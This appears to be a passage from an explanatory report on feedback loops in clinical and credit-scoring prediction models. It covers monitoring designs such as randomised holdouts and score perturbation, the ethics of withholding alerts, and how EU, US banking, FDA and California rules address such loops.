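As in the Taiwanese electrocardiogram trial, doctors who see alerts for some patients may also start to treat the silent group differently. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, suggest assigning each doctor only to patients with scores or only to patients without them. A hospital group could similarly introduce a model to one ward or hospital at a time, in random order.

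Randomising wards instead of individuals requires more patients, because people on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With 100 patients per ward and 2 percent of the variation in outcomes lying between wards, the trial would need about three times as many patients. The comparison also ends when the last ward gets the model, which may be long before the model starts to decay.

### Why stored predictions aren't enough

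In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove that the much easier approach of saving every prediction and working out the model's effect later generally fails if the model always gives the same score to patients with the same characteristics.

For example, suppose a model adds 10 percentage points to a patient's score for each warning sign, but in the records, actual risk rises by only 5 points per sign. Perhaps each sign really adds 5 points and doctors ignore the score. Or perhaps each sign adds 10 points and the treatment that the score prompts halves the risk. Every patient with four signs had a score of 40 percent, so both explanations fit the records equally well, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help to tell them apart.

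The hospital can tell the two explanations apart by randomly shifting the displayed scores a little, so that some patients with four signs have a score of 35 percent and others 45 percent. If doctors ignore the score, the two groups will do equally well. If the second explanation is right, shock will be about 5 percentage points less common in the group with the higher score. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found in simulations based on census data that a small amount of noise was enough. This works only if someone has stored the scores that doctors saw.

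A hospital can also compare patients just above and just below the alert cut-off, as suggested earlier for the sepsis model, without withholding anything they would normally receive. The standard version assumes a fixed model and cut-off, so *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts it for hospitals that change either one over time. The paper grew out of a project that used risk scores to refer older emergency patients to a fall-prevention clinic. The comparison gives little information about patients far from the cut-off, including the sickest.

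### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

Developers can also build a model that predicts two risks for each patient, one with a treatment and one without. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a readmission model that predicts risk with and without a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. The monitoring team can compare each patient's outcome with the prediction for the care the patient received.

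Doctors choose who gets an appointment. If they choose the frailest patients, a carelessly built model may learn that appointments cause readmissions. The patients who go home without an appointment will be unusually healthy, so the model will look better at identifying low-risk patients than it is. If every high-risk patient gets an appointment, nobody can check the model's predictions of what would happen to them without one. This gap in the data is likely to widen as doctors come to trust the model.

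Feng and colleagues, who include staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, simulated six ways of monitoring such a model, along with an uncorrected check of the observed figures. Each method adds up signs of poor performance over time and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. The uncorrected check raised the alarm fastest when the model got worse for everyone, partly because the model's own influence had already lowered its observed precision, but it was among the slowest in some other cases.

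The most sensitive of the corrected methods looked for groups of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme. It checks only predictions for the care that patients received, so it can work without randomisation if the records include the reasons for doctors' choices. But its alarms are harder to interpret than a fall in precision, and they may reflect a small group for whom the model was never accurate.

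Randomising treatment sped up detection when the predictions for patients with appointments went wrong, but slowed it when the errors were among patients without appointments, because ordinary practice left more patients without appointments than randomising did.

### Watching patients instead of accuracy

A hospital could put less weight on accuracy and track how many patients deteriorate or die. This could catch harm that measures of accuracy hide, as in the radiotherapy example, where the AUC rose because more patients died.

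But outcomes are poor evidence about the model itself. Ansari and colleagues point out that an accurate model won't improve outcomes if doctors ignore it or have no effective treatment to offer. A mild winter can also make a useless model look successful. Tracking outcomes is a sensible way to detect problems in the whole system, but the hospital needs one of the other methods to find their cause.

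### Is it ethical to withhold the tool?

Once doctors rely on an alert, silencing it may leave a patient worse off than if the hospital had never bought the software, because a doctor may take the silence as reassurance. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) adds that running a model silently complicates informed consent and equipoise (genuine uncertainty about which option is better, which normally justifies a randomised trial).

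Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that scoring every patient can be worse, because the hospital then has to update the score on distorted data or let it go out of date, and everyone gets the inaccurate version. Their example is a pre-eclampsia score that helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that it is best to leave about 10,300, or 2.6 percent, unscored. They had to use synthetic data and published averages, so the number is only a rough guide.

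The figures from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imply that withholding scores would lead to roughly 15 to 35 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the unscored women, while an accurate score would prevent about 600 to 1,200 cases among the others. A bad update would have to remove only about 3 percent of that benefit to cause more cases than the withholding did. This is a strong argument for withholding if only the total number of cases matters, but it doesn't settle whether it is fair to ask those particular women to bear the extra risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that their approach is unsuitable where leaving even one person without a score would be unacceptable.

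The objection is also weaker when nobody knows whether the tool works. According to *Transforming sepsis management*, prospective trials support fewer than 10 percent of the AI medical devices approved in the United States. A tool can become standard care without good evidence that it helps patients, so the silent group may lose nothing.

Scarcity can justify randomisation too. If a hospital can phone only some of its patients, choosing them by lottery doesn't reduce the number who get help. The University of Michigan's review board classified the phone-call trial as quality improvement and waived the need for consent. That decision is a reasonable precedent for phone calls but a weak one for withholding a sepsis alert that has been shown to save lives. For such an alert, a hospital could randomise only patients whose scores are close to the cut-off, for whom the right decision is least certain.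 Lenders limit the cost of random approvals in a similar way.

### What to record from the first day

Several of these methods need information that a hospital can't reconstruct later, including some from before the launch. A monitoring team should keep:

- Treatment and outcome records for all patients from at least a year before the launch. Without them, the team can't estimate how many treatments the model added.
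- Every score as it stood when the model produced it, with the inputs, the model version and the cut-off. Davis and colleagues could study Vanderbilt's models because the hospital had stored its live predictions. Running a model again later may give different scores, because staff have since added to the records.
- Whether the alert appeared, who opened it and when. If the hospital silences some alerts at random, it should also record each patient's chance of being in the silent group.
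- The times of tests and treatments, and whether the doctor already suspected the problem. One extra question on the alert screen could capture this, although busy doctors may not answer it carefully.
- The same information for patients without alerts, including how often staff checked on them. This is the only way to notice that silence has become reassurance.
- Outcomes that don't depend on the alert or the treatment, such as death, alongside the event that the model predicts.
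- The date of every new protocol, laboratory test, software update or other model that could affect the same patients. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend giving a team of clinicians and technical staff the job of watching for such changes in advance.
- Complaints from doctors and nurses, who may notice that a model has stopped being useful before any statistic changes.

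## What the rules require of banks, hospitals and developers

A hospital or bank that kept all of these records could at least look for a feedback loop, but few rules require it to. Regulators in Europe and the United States mostly ask for accuracy checks, human review and controls on updates. These measures help only if they reveal or limit a model's effect on its own data.

### Europe's duty on systems that keep learning

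The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is unusual because it explicitly mentions feedback loops. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include credit-scoring models and many AI medical devices. Article 15(4) (European Commission, *Article 15*) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Their developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and address any loops that remain.

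The duty applies to the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The hospital or bank that uses the system has no matching duty under this article, although it decides how staff respond to predictions and holds the records of what staff did.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret "continue to learn" as online learning, in which a model keeps updating itself as data arrive. On that reading, the duty does not cover most of the hospital and lending models described so far, which stay fixed until someone retrains them. A fixed model can still change its surroundings. The ECMO model, for example, causes deaths from the day the hospital starts following it, years before any retraining.

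Nolte and colleagues think Article 15(1) may still require developers of fixed models to deal with loops, because it requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's life. But consistency is a poor test for a loop. The Act doesn't define it, and Nolte and colleagues suggest it could mean that a measure such as accuracy varies little over time. A sepsis alert that prevents shock would do badly on this test because its measured accuracy falls when treatment works. The model at the withholding hospital would eventually do well, even though it had doubled the number of deaths.

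The word "biased" causes a similar problem. The first sepsis model's predictions were accurate when it made them, so its developer could argue that no biased output had influenced anything. The retrained model would still underestimate the danger to an untreated patient.

None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed those for credit scoring and similar uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original timetable would have raised costs too much.

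Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If regulators treat retraining on new records as a significant change, some companies may avoid the new duties by not retraining their old models. Otherwise, a model could be retrained for years on records influenced by its own decisions and remain exempt.

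The same regulation now allows banks and hospitals that use a high-risk system to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. A bank could use this permission to check for a feedback loop in which its rejections drive one ethnic group away, but the regulation states that it is not obliged to check.

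The AI Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. A recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces from this monitoring. That could include patrol records, which a developer would need to detect the runaway loop that Ensign and colleagues described. The July regulation removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan and requires it instead to publish a voluntary template by September 2027. This gives companies more flexibility, but the Commission can no longer use a standard plan to make all of them record how people acted on predictions.

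### Guidance for American banks

From 2011, American banks managed their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 26-2 describes two checks that matter for feedback loops. Ongoing monitoring evaluates whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. If outputs and outcomes keep diverging, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model.

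The bank described earlier, which wrongly refused all self-employed applicants, would pass the second check because the people it misjudged had no loans to compare. SR 26-2 allows a bank to approve a random sample of rejected applicants to find such errors, but doesn't call for this.

Older guidance came slightly closer to describing a loop. The OCC (1997) told banks in a bulletin that when a credit-scoring model deteriorated, they could review their lending strategies "to determine their effect on the credit scoring model". According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance rescinds that bulletin. This probably matters little, because the advice applied only after a bank had noticed a problem, and the bank in the example would never notice one.

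SR 26-2 is more useful where several models interact, because it recommends assessing risk across all of a bank's models, including those that depend on one another or share data. A bank that did this might notice that its pricing model was causing defaults that its approval model was then trained on. But the assessment would cover only that bank's models, so it would not reveal ten banks selling the same asset under the same rule.

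The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with unusually complex models. It is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank simply for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because regulators consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that SR 11-7 was a bad fit for language models but objects to removing it without a replacement. It notes that when several agents work on one process, each agent's output becomes the next one's input, so an error can spread through all of them. Another American Banker opinion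 article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the exclusion, arguing that any fixed framework would soon be out of date. It adds that SR 11-7 dealt with the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models.

Bank regulators were asking banks about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. State agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of American banks, also have a set of questions and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want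 Congress to reverse the federal approach to agentic AI.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence". The framework ranks systems by the possible consequences of failure, so a simple program that can move money may count as riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This ranking also suits feedback loops, because a simple rule can cause a fire sale. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. An examiner could ask how an agent's actions affect its later inputs, but the framework doesn't require the bank to find out.

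### Approving a medical device's updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews significant changes to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan when it first submits the device for review. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts: the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the device's model as the plan describes without applying again.

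The guidance covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model and evaluate the result. It doesn't specifically require the manufacturer to separate patients whose care the device changed from those whose care it didn't, and a plan without that separation could allow a harmful update.

Suppose a manufacturer's plan for its sepsis alert allows an update whenever the new version is better calibrated on the latest year's patients. A model retrained after a year of successful treatment prompted by the alerts would pass easily, because it would predict the lower rate of shock that the treatment produced. The alerts could then stop and shock could return to its old level, even though the manufacturer had followed the plan.

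A better plan would test the new version on patients whose alerts the hospital had silenced at random. Far more of them would go into shock than the new version predicted, so the version would fail the test. The FDA could already ask for such a test, since manufacturers have to propose a testing method. However, some software falls outside device regulation, including certain tools that let doctors independently review the basis for a recommendation.

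Published studies may not fill the gap. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. It includes details of the treatments patients received, where relevant. But Balcarcel and colleagues point out that it doesn't require researchers to report how predictions, and the treatments that follow, might affect a model's performance after launch. Researchers studying the sepsis alert could therefore complete the checklist without warning hospitals that its measured accuracy would fall if the alert worked.

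Balcarcel and colleagues want regulators to require real-time audits, surveillance after launch and periodic recalibration. The audits and surveillance would help if the audits covered treatment as well as accuracy. Mandatory recalibration could do harm, as it would with the sepsis alert.

### A doctor's signature on the insurer's decision

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, regulates how health insurers use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool must use the patient's own medical history and can't rely solely on group data. Insurers must also periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes and let state regulators inspect it.

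The law would limit a feedback loop if reviewers regularly caught the tool's mistakes. The experiments on AI advice give some reason to doubt that they will, because people's judgements can move towards a model's. Reviewers may also have too little time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's description of its process. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so a signature alone is weak evidence that a doctor reviewed the claim.

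Human review can make a feedback loop harder to see. If a doctor signs a denial recommended by an AI and the patient doesn't appeal, the insurer's records show a denial by a doctor. A model later trained on those records would learn the AI's recommendation as if it were independent medical judgement. To prevent this, an insurer could record the AI's recommendation separately and have other doctors, who can't see it, recheck a random sample of denials.

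No published study appears to have measured whether the California law has changed denials or patients' health. The law probably has little effect on the billing dispute, because it covers decisions about medical necessity, while many of those disagreements are about which diagnosis a hospital may bill for. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care directly.

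### Nobody sees the whole loop

Even organisations that follow every rule may miss a loop because each has only some of the evidence.

| | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and the history of model versions | Records of who saw each prediction and what they did |
| Hospital or bank | Its own decisions and outcomes | The vendor's training data and results from other users |
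| Insurer | Claims from many hospitals | The notes and test results behind the claims |
| Regulator | Companies' applications and reports of serious incidents | Gradual changes that nobody reports as an incident |

The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may not give a bank the code, data or method behind its model, but still expects the principles of model risk management to apply. The bank can compare the vendor's predictions with its own loan outcomes, but it may not be able to tell whether the latest version was trained on loans that the previous version selected. The vendor could tell, but it has less reason to check, because vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees while regulators hold the bank accountable, according to American Banker.

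Incident reports are a particularly poor way to find a slow loop. The AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or similar event that leads to a death, serious damage to health or another major harm. When a retrained alert stops firing for one group of patients, the software is working as designed. Some of these patients will die, but a doctor reviewing a single case may see only a death from sepsis.

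Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a model may be out of date by the end of a randomised trial, which can take several years. If developers retrain every three months, a three-year trial of the first version will finish after about twelve updates. A regulator could instead test the whole process, including the rule for retraining, but doctors would then learn less about the version they are using.

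Regular inspections can miss a loop if they happen at the wrong interval. On the sepsis ward that retrained its model every year on one year of records, the predicted risk alternated between 40 and 20 percent. An inspector who came every second year would see the same figure each time and conclude that the model was stable. Regulators could avoid this by asking for every version's predictions since launch, which a company can store cheaply.

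### Sharing data and the cost of new duties

Sharing data across an industry could solve some of these problems. In the earlier calculation, detecting a fall in the rate of deterioration from 40 to 38 percent required about 9,200 patients in each group. A hospital that could add 300 patients to each group a year would need about 30 years. Fifty similar hospitals pooling their data would need about seven months, if each silenced alerts at random and recorded outcomes in the same way.

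Banks could also pool repayment records, so that a bank that refused an applicant could see whether that person repaid a loan from another bank. In trading, only someone with data from many firms can see that the firms are all about to sell the same asset, which is why the Bank of England runs exercises across the whole financial system.

The shared records would have to include predictions and decisions as well as outcomes. If a thousand hospitals pooled only patients' outcomes, their dataset would be larger but just as distorted. Sharing can also strengthen a loop if everyone uses the pooled data to train one model. Separate banks may make different mistakes, so an applicant refused by one can try another, but a shared model could refuse the same person everywhere. Pooling data for monitoring while keeping the models separate would reduce this risk, but it would still expose more medical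 and financial records to theft or misuse.

One objection to further duties is the work and expense of complying with them. The European Union concluded that compliance with the AI Act had already been more burdensome than expected, partly because companies lacked the standards they needed. New duties would be hardest on small hospitals and banks, which have fewer specialists and less data to test. The duties could also delay useful updates. The children's admission model mentioned earlier lost accuracy over five years without retraining, and a hospital that had to prove each update free of feedback might update less often.

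A law requiring every developer to estimate the size of its model's feedback loop would also be hard to justify scientifically, because even the best-equipped researchers can't reliably produce that estimate. Researchers have not yet measured a complete loop in a hospital, and many predictions barely change what staff do. Under such a law, many companies would probably pay consultants to write a reassuring report.

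These objections are strong against a general duty to prove that a model has no harmful loop, but much weaker against a duty to store each prediction and the decision that followed it, because hospitals and banks already record much of this and can't reconstruct the rest later. A universal rule to silence some alerts at random is harder to justify. Regulators could require it only for models that affect many people or control access to scarce treatment, and exempt any alert that good trials have shown to save lives.
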